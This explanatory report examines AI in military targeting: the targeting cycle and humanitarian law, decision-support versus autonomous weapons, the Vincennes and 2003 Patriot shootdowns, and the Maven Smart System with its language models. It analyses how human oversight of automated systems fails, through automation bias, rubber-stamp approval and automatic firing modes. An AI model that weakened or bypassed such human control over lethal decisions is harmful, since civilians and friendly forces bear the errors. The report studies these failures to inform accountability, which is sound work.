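# Military AI in Command and Control: Effects on Combat Decisions, Accountability and Human Oversight

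## How a strike decision is made and where AI enters it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find and rank targets, propose plans and guide weapons. In most of these uses, a person still formally decides whether to attack. However, it is hard to tell from the approval alone how much that person really decided, because a strike results from many smaller decisions. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders each make some of these decisions, sometimes days apart, and software can now do part of the work at nearly every stage.

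Command and control (C2) is the people, procedures and equipment through which a commander directs forces. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions from Australian doctrine. Command means holding responsibility, authority and accountability, and using them to decide and to lead. Control is narrower and concerns how orders are carried out. Forces differ in how far down the ranks they delegate decisions. Many Western armed forces say they follow "mission command", an approach with Prussian roots in which the commander states the purpose of an operation and the acceptable risk, then lets subordinates work out the method. A strike decision may therefore fall to a general with a full staff or to a junior officer acting on delegated authority.

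### A planned target, step by step

Suppose an enemy army gets its fuel from a depot on the edge of a town, and American forces want to destroy the depot. They would follow the targeting cycle, in which they set aims, then find, check and approve a target, strike it and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the cycle into six phases, which often overlap in practice.

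The commander first states objectives, in this case perhaps halting an armoured advance, and issues guidance on priorities, how staff must identify targets and who may approve what. Intelligence analysts then study the enemy's fuel supply as a system. They estimate how much the depot contributes, how long the enemy could run on reserves and how quickly repair crews could reopen the depot. Targeting officers ("targeteers" in American jargon) open an electronic folder for the depot, fill it with intelligence, coordinates and legal information, and pick the exact points a weapon should hit.

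If the depot might also serve civilians, the commander can then ask intelligence agencies outside the command to confirm what it is. The US military calls this vetting and treats it as optional because the agencies could not keep up if every target needed it. A validation board then decides whether attacking the depot would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders on when forces may fire. Staff also keep a no-strike list of places such as hospitals and schools, and must update it as new information arrives. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander and reviews the choice of target and forces.

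Once the board has accepted the depot, specialists work out which munition would do the required damage and how many are needed. Trained staff estimate the likely collateral damage, meaning the civilian deaths, injuries and property damage the attack would cause. Under the manual, no casualty figure can settle the matter by itself, and cases above a set level of concern go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Planners then place the depot on a prioritised list, which may hold more targets than the available forces can attack, and the commander approves, rejects or amends that list. By this point targeteers have condensed the folder into a short brief. The commander who signs may never have seen the raw imagery and depends, as commanders did before AI, on what other people chose to keep in.

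The unit that receives the order plans the mission in detail. Before firing, it must confirm that the depot is at the location given in the folder and is still a lawful target. If the intelligence turns out to be wrong, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike. After a strike, analysts assess the damage and may recommend a second attack.

When a target such as a convoy appears without warning, staff use a compressed version of this process called dynamic targeting. They find, fix, track, target, engage and assess it, usually within the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence as in the full process, but accept that staff may know less about a fleeting target when they attack it. The crew of an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete almost every step themselves, with much less coordination and a shorter approval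 process.

### The three legal rules

The lawyer's advice is based on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in war. Three of its rules apply to almost every strike. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, combatants, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. A school in ordinary use is a civilian object and may not be attacked, but it can become a lawful target if enemy troops take up positions in it, and can cease to be one if they leave. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. For example, destroying a nearly empty fuel tank would not justify collapsing the inhabited apartment block beside it. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians,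 for instance by striking the depot at night, when its civilian workers are at home.

Each rule requires a judgement about a particular place and time. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) insists that people must make that judgement. They may use software to inform it, but they still have the duty to comply with the law.

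### Where AI enters the cycle

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) objects to the term because it covers tools so different that a fault in one may be absent from another. In the case of the depot, image-recognition software could pick out fuel tanks and lorries in satellite or drone pictures, which analysts used to do by eye. Other programs merge data from several sensors. Palantir, an American software company, advertises a product called MetaConstellation that combines satellite, radar and acoustic data with ship-tracking signals and social media posts, and alerts users when the data match conditions they have set.

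Ranking software puts candidate targets in order. When the candidates are people, it may score them by how closely their movements, calls and contacts resemble those of known suspects. Later in the process, software can help match weapons to targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, mentions an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition. Language models, AI systems trained on text that write answers, summaries and plans, can draft briefings and suggest courses of action. One product can combine several of these functions, as the American Maven Smart System does. Blanchard and Bruun judged in mid-2025 that only the first phase, setting the aims of targeting, was largely untouched by AI, and that its use there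 was still more aspiration than practice.

At the other end of the cycle, software guides the weapon. Ukrainian manufacturers sell "last mile" modules that steer a drone to its target after jamming cuts the pilot's link. South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile uses an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that these would make less than ten hours of film, and question whether that is enough for a weapon likely to kill people. The comparison is loose because well-chosen stills vary more than successive film frames, but a large number of images is not evidence that the algorithm is reliable.

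These tools make different mistakes. Image software can mistake a farmer's water tank for a fuel store, while a program that analyses intercepted calls may flag a harmless local idiom. The ICRC warns that chaining the tools together makes matters worse, because an error in one system can pass into the next. For example, a mislabelled building could get a high score that puts it on a list, and a language model could then draft a plan from that list that looks complete despite the error. Training data also goes out of date in war, since each side keeps changing its behaviour to surprise the other. However, the ICRC also sees uses that could protect civilians, such as software that tracks where they are or recognises the emblem on a hospital roof.

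### Advice and autonomy

Most of the tools above are decision-support systems (DSS), software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans, which a person may accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to the American definition in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

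If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank, it attacks unless something stops it. Blanchard and Bruun observe that the same mistake by a DSS leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Users of an autonomous weapon therefore have to limit the type of target, area and duration beforehand, while users of a DSS need the means to question its output.

Some weapons can operate with or without human approval of each engagement. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator orders each engagement, and an automatic mode, in which it fires without that order. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can carry out a whole mission alone, although its operator reportedly still makes the final decision on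 each target. The article also describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks nearby, it is unclear whether the commander or the software chose those targets.

Routine use can also blur the line between a decision-support system (DSS) and an autonomous weapon. An officer might receive eighty recommendations in a shift, see a location and a score for each, and have time for little more than a click. That officer formally makes each decision but adds almost nothing to it, and has become what the ICRC calls a "human rubber stamp". Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that DSS have received too little scrutiny because people take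 them for mere aids, when they can displace human judgement from decisions that the law expects humans to make. A high approval rate alone does not prove that this has happened, since officers would also approve accurate recommendations. Proof would require knowing whether the officer could have spotted a bad one. The distinction still matters because an officer using a DSS could prevent an attack by refusing to approve it, whereas an autonomous weapon does not need anyone's approval to attack.

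Military writers often describe these arrangements by a person's position relative to a "loop" of sensing, choosing and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop an attack that the machine has begun. With a human out of the loop, the weapon proceeds and nobody is in a position to intervene. The Israeli Harpy drone, which has been able to detect and attack enemy radars since the early 1990s, is arguably an early example of the last.

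The labels describe a person's place in the decision process, but not whether that person has the knowledge, time and power to make the decision their own, which advocates of "meaningful human control" demand. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, considers the human in the loop a false comfort. She points to US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example shows that human intervention can do harm, but choosing a target, unlike a launch, often has no single outcome known to be right.

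### Trust, error and the organisation around the software

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, software labels a bus garage as a fuel depot, and the analyst approves the label even though the buses are visible in the picture. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine raised no alarm. The software might give no warning about civilians, so nobody watches the footage that shows families sheltering by the fence. The ICRC notes that automation bias is especially strong under the pressure and stress of war.

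Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting a machine's output more often than its accuracy warrants. An officer who once trusted the software when it was wrong about a barn may later ignore its correct warning that civilians have moved into the depot's offices. Experiments can measure how common either failing is among soldiers. Because of both failings, the software's accuracy when tested without its users does not predict how accurate the strikes will be.

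For this reason many researchers call military AI "sociotechnical," meaning that its results depend on the combination of software, data, staffing, training, deadlines and orders. For example, two headquarters might use the same ranking program. One has ten analysts, a full day for each list and orders to drop any doubtful target. The other has two analysts, an hour for each list and a commander who asks every evening why the list is so short. The second headquarters will very probably strike more of the wrong targets, even though the program is equally accurate in both.

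Software also influences its users. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Geneva Academy researcher Anna Greipl writes that developers build assumptions into a program, and its output then affects what users notice and trust. In her example, software that looks for threats in the way people walk or behave may flag a civilian who uses a walking aid if its training data contain few disabled people. An operator who already expected a threat is unlikely to catch the mistake. Kahn is more hopeful about the users, because armed forces have unusual control over how their members train, test equipment and follow procedure, and so may be able to correct habits that better software would not fix.

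It is therefore useful to ask three questions about any strike that involved software. First, what could the person who approved it know beyond what the screen showed? An officer with the original imagery and a second source can catch errors that a score alone would not reveal. Second, how much time did that person have, given the other decisions in the queue? Third, what would have happened if the officer had refused? The attack might have stopped, someone else might have approved it, or the refusal might have ended the officer's career.

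## Errors with the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems

Air defence crews have faced such questions since the 1980s, often with only minutes to answer. Two American systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptor missiles to them. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that both can attack without human approval under set conditions. In the accidents described here, the software followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data. An Aegis crew shot down an airliner in 1988 because of beliefs that the system's data contradicted. In 2003 Patriot units destroyed two friendly aircraft after the Patriot software reported enemy missiles that did not exist.

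### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Its captain, Will Rogers, had reason to fear an air attack as well. Iraq had mistakenly hit the frigate USS Stark the year before, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to the airfield at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. Airliners also used the airfield. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from there for Dubai at 10:17 local time, 27 minutes late, with 290 people aboard and on a route that led towards the ship.

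The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report after the rear admiral who led the inquiry. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes and found that the two diverged as the aircraft came closer.

| Local time | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What the crew reported or later recalled |
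|---|---|---|---|
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | Unknown aircraft, assumed to be an enemy |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | "Possible F-14" |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 | Officers tell their superior that an F-14 is approaching |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | Some sailors recall that it began to descend |
| 10:23 | 14 | 12,000 | Repeated reports of falling altitude |
| 10:24 | 10 | 12,950 | Missile launch; sailors recall 6,000 to 10,000 feet |

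The F-14 report came from a misread identification signal. Under a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), an aircraft's transponder answers radio queries with a code. Flight 655 sent only a Mode III code, 6760. Both civil and military aircraft use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. As the airliner left Bandar Abbas, the sailor in charge of identification selected it on a separate IFF display. The display kept querying the area around the airfield after the airliner had flown out of it, because he did not move the setting for about 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so a military aircraft on the ground probably answered. He saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it over the internal voice circuit. Another sailor then typed "F-14" next to the track on the large screen, where others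 could mistake the guess for data.

Aegis itself never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. A sailor checked the published schedule for the flight but missed it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One officer stood and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. At about this time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another to bear, which threw books and loose equipment across the room.

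The large screen could not display altitude as it changed, so an officer had to check it on a smaller display on his own console. Rogers did not usually do this, because he thought his operators were better at reading it. One sailor was calling out that the aircraft was descending, although his console should have displayed a steady climb. The air warfare officer beside Rogers could have checked the reports on his console, but he passed them on without checking them and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, but he held off and turned the firing key when it was about 10 miles away. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet while it was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor.

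Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which he became convinced that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. Fogarty also allowed that somebody might simply have mistaken the decreasing distance for the altitude. One supervisor later remembered reading 7,800 feet before the missiles struck, but the tapes showed the aircraft at that height 33 seconds after the impact, as it fell into the sea.

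President Reagan called the shooting "a proper defensive action" on the day it happened (Reagan Library, 1988). Fogarty wrote that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. He nevertheless judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and recommended no discipline for him or his crew. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, still sent the air warfare officer a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on the advice of Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty also found that Rogers had followed the rules of engagement, but the Pentagon removed most of those rules from the published report, so outsiders cannot check that finding.

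Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an attacker could also have flown at 13,000 feet and the aircraft was still approaching without answering warnings. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Crowe's point about attackers is fair, but Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. The captain of USS Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, although it was passing his ship instead of heading for it and he was not fighting gunboats. The unanswered warnings were also weak evidence of hostility. Several were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an F-14, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the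 emergency channel.

Aegis tracked the aircraft climbing and picked up a code that both civil and military aircraft used, but Crowe pointed out that the system could not tell one type of aircraft from another. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore overstates what the system did by claiming that it correctly identified a civilian airliner. The paper also presents the case as algorithm aversion, but the crew did not distrust machines in general. They put too much faith in one brief IFF reading and then, under stress, failed to consult the more reliable data on their consoles.

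### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot's software classifies what its radar detects by speed, flight path and other features, including whether the object answers an IFF query. An operator must authorise each attack in semi-automatic mode, but can only stop one in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army for more than 35 years, considers that level of automation reasonable for Safeguard, since almost anything it detected in a nuclear war would have been a warhead. But Patriot monitors lower airspace, where friendly aircraft, airliners and enemy missiles may all appear together.

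During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot's main task was to stop ballistic missiles, but units could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot unit's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the unit. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

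The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes several failures behind the decision to fire. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of those Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Nobody had loaded the Patriot unit's system with the codes for another IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its only link to headquarters was a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the unit was isolated, not that the system fired by itself.

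The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide, and thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), an Army report by Hawley, puts the decision time at under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. In either case, the crew followed their rules of engagement and had little information that could have contradicted the screen.

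Commanders responded by ordering launchers into standby, so that a person would check again before anything fired. On 2 April this precaution contributed to another death. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the units were in automatic mode with a target already on the system, so a launcher fired as soon as it became ready. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004).

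An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight. The officer either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false classification, but in the F/A-18 case the officer gave an order whose effect he misunderstood, and nobody made a separate decision to fire.

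The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and none caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or roughly one per 20,000 sorties. American Patriot units made only 11 engagements, however, so 18% of their engagements destroyed friendly aircraft. When real targets are this rare, even a tiny error rate can make mistakes a large share of all engagements.

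The board also criticised the IFF equipment, which had performed poorly in exercises for years without anyone fixing it, and the weak links between Patriot units and other air defences. It found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

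### Would a human in the loop have helped?

Vincennes already had a human in the loop, a safeguard often proposed after accidents like these. Rogers had to approve the launch, and he had already withheld approval once, at 20 miles. He also asked his superior, the commander of the joint task force, who agreed to the attack but told him to warn the aircraft first. That commander had no usable live data link to check what the ship told him, so both officers approved the attack based on the same false report.

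According to the British account, the Patriot crew made the decision to fire on the Tornado. They had the authority to refuse, but they believed that a missile was about to hit them and had no second source to check this against. Before a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, commanders had put a human check back into an automatic process, but the officer who operated it did not realise that his order would cause a launch.

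Human approval could have prevented these deaths only if the people involved had had more information. An officer on Vincennes needed to check the altitude on his own console. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed the missing codes or a working link to headquarters. In the other 2003 shootdown, the battalion officer needed to know which mode his units were in. Removing people from the decision would not have reliably prevented the errors either. Software alone might have spared Flight 655, but Patriot's software misidentified both aircraft in 2003.

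### Why reliable machines are hard to supervise

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley does not think people can reliably stay alert in those conditions. A system that is nearly always right gives its operators little to do and few mistakes to learn from. Their attention drifts, and after months without an error, checking the output starts to feel pointless. Laboratory studies of automation bias find a similar tendency.

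Operators who rarely classify tracks by hand also become slower and worse at it, yet they must take over in the cases the software handles poorly. They then have a minute or less to work out what is happening, decide whether the software is wrong and intervene. Simulators help, but operators cannot easily rehearse extreme situations that nobody has foreseen.

The Army made this worse by cutting both the training and the experience of its Patriot crews after the system's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 bred confidence in its automatic mode. Hawley found that tests before 2003 had exposed classification errors, but the information did not reach operator training. Developers assumed that operators would catch such mistakes and never tested whether they could. The Army's inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". Hawley had warned of these dangers in an unpublished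 1992 paper, and an investigator told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong. That paper was the basis for *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), published after the losses.

More training could reduce these errors, but the Army struggled to provide it. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, which the Army had developed partly in response to the losses, crews still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors continued when tests departed from the script, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became expert. The Pentagon requires "positive human control" of such systems, but in his experience this could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console. He argues that a poorly trained crew leaves a system fully automatic in practice, whatever its formal mode.

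ARI goes further, arguing that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service, and therefore wants certification before the government awards a contract. The Vincennes case offers some support for this view, since the crew could not add live altitude to the large screen during a battle. The Patriot case offers weaker support, because the Army could have loaded the missing codes and trained its crews differently without building a new system.

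### The case for automatic missile defence

Defenders of automation reply that people are too slow to conduct missile defence without it, and Hawley, despite his criticism, largely agrees. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to carry out each step of an interception, and a large salvo would overwhelm operators who checked every target. Operators who trust the software too little may let missiles through. Crowe made a related case for sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf. He argued that Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles could reach a ship within seconds of launch and that no American vessel was better able to stop them.

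Restricting an air defence system can also make it less effective. After the F/A-18 loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the war, because permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles for Patriot to intercept after the order.

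The argument for automatic operation is strongest for a mass attack, which Patriot crews did not face in 2003. The Defense Science Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic procedure, but found it a poor match for a war with so few enemy missiles and so many friendly aircraft. It also expected future wars to combine missile attacks with crowded skies, and neither of Patriot's modes suits both. Some remedies avoid the choice between modes by removing false alarms before they reach the crew. The board proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry called for classification criteria based on the missiles Iraq actually had. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed that inquiry, also recommended an identification friend or foe (IFF) check after every take-off. This could have revealed the Tornado's fault hours before the Patriot crew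 had to decide, within a minute, whether to fire.

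## The Maven Smart System

US forces use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system (DSS), to find targets and plan strikes. Unlike Patriot's rule-based software, it relies partly on image recognition trained on examples. A Patriot crew in 2003 had to judge one sudden alarm, while a headquarters using Maven may have to judge hundreds of recommendations in a day.

### From drone video to every US command

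Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to search drone video, because drones recorded more footage than analysts could watch. Developers trained software on pictures in which people had labelled objects such as vehicles, until it could find similar objects in new footage. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over the work.

American forces were already using the software by then. It reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. Shabibi takes the date from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

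Palantir's Maven Smart System puts data from many sensors on one screen, along with the tools for acting on them. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces its spread. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, without much success, but had made it central to its targeting by 2022. Maven had 20,000 active users in 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026.

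In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a status that makes it easier to fund over many years. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

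Many of these users do not choose targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). He says it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

### One detection, from sensor to strike

Suppose a drone films a lorry carrying a missile launcher. The video enters Maven alongside radar signals, satellite images and electronic communications. Recognition software marks the lorry as a probable launcher, and Maven places it on a shared map of friendly and enemy positions. An analyst should compare the mark with the original video and look for a second source, such as a radio signal from the same place.

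If the launcher looks real, a user can nominate it as a target by clicking on the screen. Maven then identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack and proposes courses of action, including the munition and the direction of attack. Stanley described these steps at a Palantir conference in March 2026, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Pentagon policy still requires a person to select the target, and the legal review and collateral damage estimate still apply. After the strike, Maven can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

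Stanley said that commanders previously had to consult eight or nine systems to do all this. Using one system saves time and prevents copying errors, since nobody has to retype coordinates. It may also remove a chance to catch a mistake, because an officer retyping the coordinates might notice that they point to a clinic.

### What the language model does

In late 2024, Palantir's system gained Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of its role differ. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that helped users operate Maven's other parts and did not itself recommend targets. The article adds that Maven could already combine data and assess damage before it had a language model. Klare writes that commanders could use Maven with Claude to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders,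 and rank them by strategic importance. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranked targets "semi-autonomously" and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

These accounts may partly describe the same thing. An officer might ask for every air defence radar in a province, most important first, and Claude might pass the request to other software and write up the result. But a person or a program still has to judge which radars are most important, and the reports do not show how much of that ranking Claude did. A well-written legal justification could also reassure a hurried officer more than the evidence warrants.

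Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon dropped Anthropic after a dispute (covered in a later section) over the limits the company set on military use. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Several models have taken Claude's place. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as openly available ones such as Nvidia's Nemotron. People who build applications on the system choose among them, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar also said the change had no operational impact. If so, that supports Defense One's view that Maven did not depend on Claude.

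Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Neither comparison measures how often each model makes mistakes. When a headquarters switches models, its staff also have to learn the new model's weaknesses, and if users choose their own models, those weaknesses may differ from one user to the next.

### The military's case

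The best-known evidence for Maven comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 about 20 of its soldiers did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the smaller team had outperformed the larger one. Commanders value faster targeting because it lets a force hit an enemy's launchers before they move and strike again before repairs are finished.

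Sankar similarly says that 1,000 strikes in one day once took 50 people two weeks to plan, and that one person can now plan them in four hours. He rejects the idea that AI picks the targets and describes targeting as a process in which software does part of the work. Even so, four hours for 1,000 strikes is about 14 seconds of that person's time per strike. The four-hour figure is plausible only if other people have already checked the targets or the software handles most of the detail.

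Both comparisons measure staffing and hours, not mistakes. Computers and communications also improved in the nineteen years between the two headquarters, so Maven may not account for all of the saving. However, large staffs have made terrible errors without Maven. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American attack on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. A fair test would compare errors per strike with and without the software.

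In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, responded to concerns about human control. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he wrote, adding that AI could reduce work that took hours or days to seconds. His statement rules out autonomous weapon systems but does not specify how much the person approving a target knows about it or how long they have to review it.

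Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that the armed forces should use software like Maven for much more than targeting. Their first example is artillery resupply. Units that use Maven to find targets faster also run out of shells faster, and software could help plan resupply, which requires a huge amount of information and coordination. Their other example is the air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours to plan and coordinate a day's flights. They think AI could shorten it considerably and free many of the staff who work on it.

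The tools they propose do not yet exist, so these gains are forecasts. The air tasking cycle also includes developing targets and choosing weapons for them, so the proposal for that cycle is only partly "beyond targeting". They expect the main obstacle to be data, much of which sits in slides and spreadsheets that each unit formats differently. They recommend deploying the software in command centres during real operations to give users experience and engineers feedback.

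### Accuracy

Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder it. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's book, which says the first generation of the software also fell below 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10%. All these figures describe older versions of Maven and may not apply to the current one.

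A single accuracy percentage also does not show which kinds of mistakes the software makes. If Maven classified 60 of 100 vehicles correctly, the 40 errors could all be launchers it missed, which the enemy would keep. They could also be ordinary lorries it labelled as launchers, in which case a strike may kill the 40 drivers.

Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful because it can search footage that nobody would otherwise watch, and analysts can then discard its false alarms. But checking detections takes time, and the software's confidence scores may be a poor guide to which ones need it. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program, separate from Maven, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. According to Air Force Times, Major General Daniel Simpson blamed the training data and called the program "confidently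 wrong".

### Strikes in Syria, Iraq and Somalia

Maven can also contribute to a wrongful death when it identifies an object correctly. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to Shabibi. Two farm workers died, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

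If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal error was to treat the people inside as a threat. Detecting a vehicle could not establish that they were one. But without Maven, the commander might never have known the vehicle was there.

In February 2024, the US military publicly linked Maven to particular strikes. On the night of 2–3 February, American forces had attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three people at a US base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped "to identify where there might be threats". Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* describes this as probably the military's first such public statement.

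One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military first found it "more likely than not" that the night's attacks had killed two civilians. A review released in 2025 accepted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. His family received a letter of condolence but, according to his brother, no compensation.

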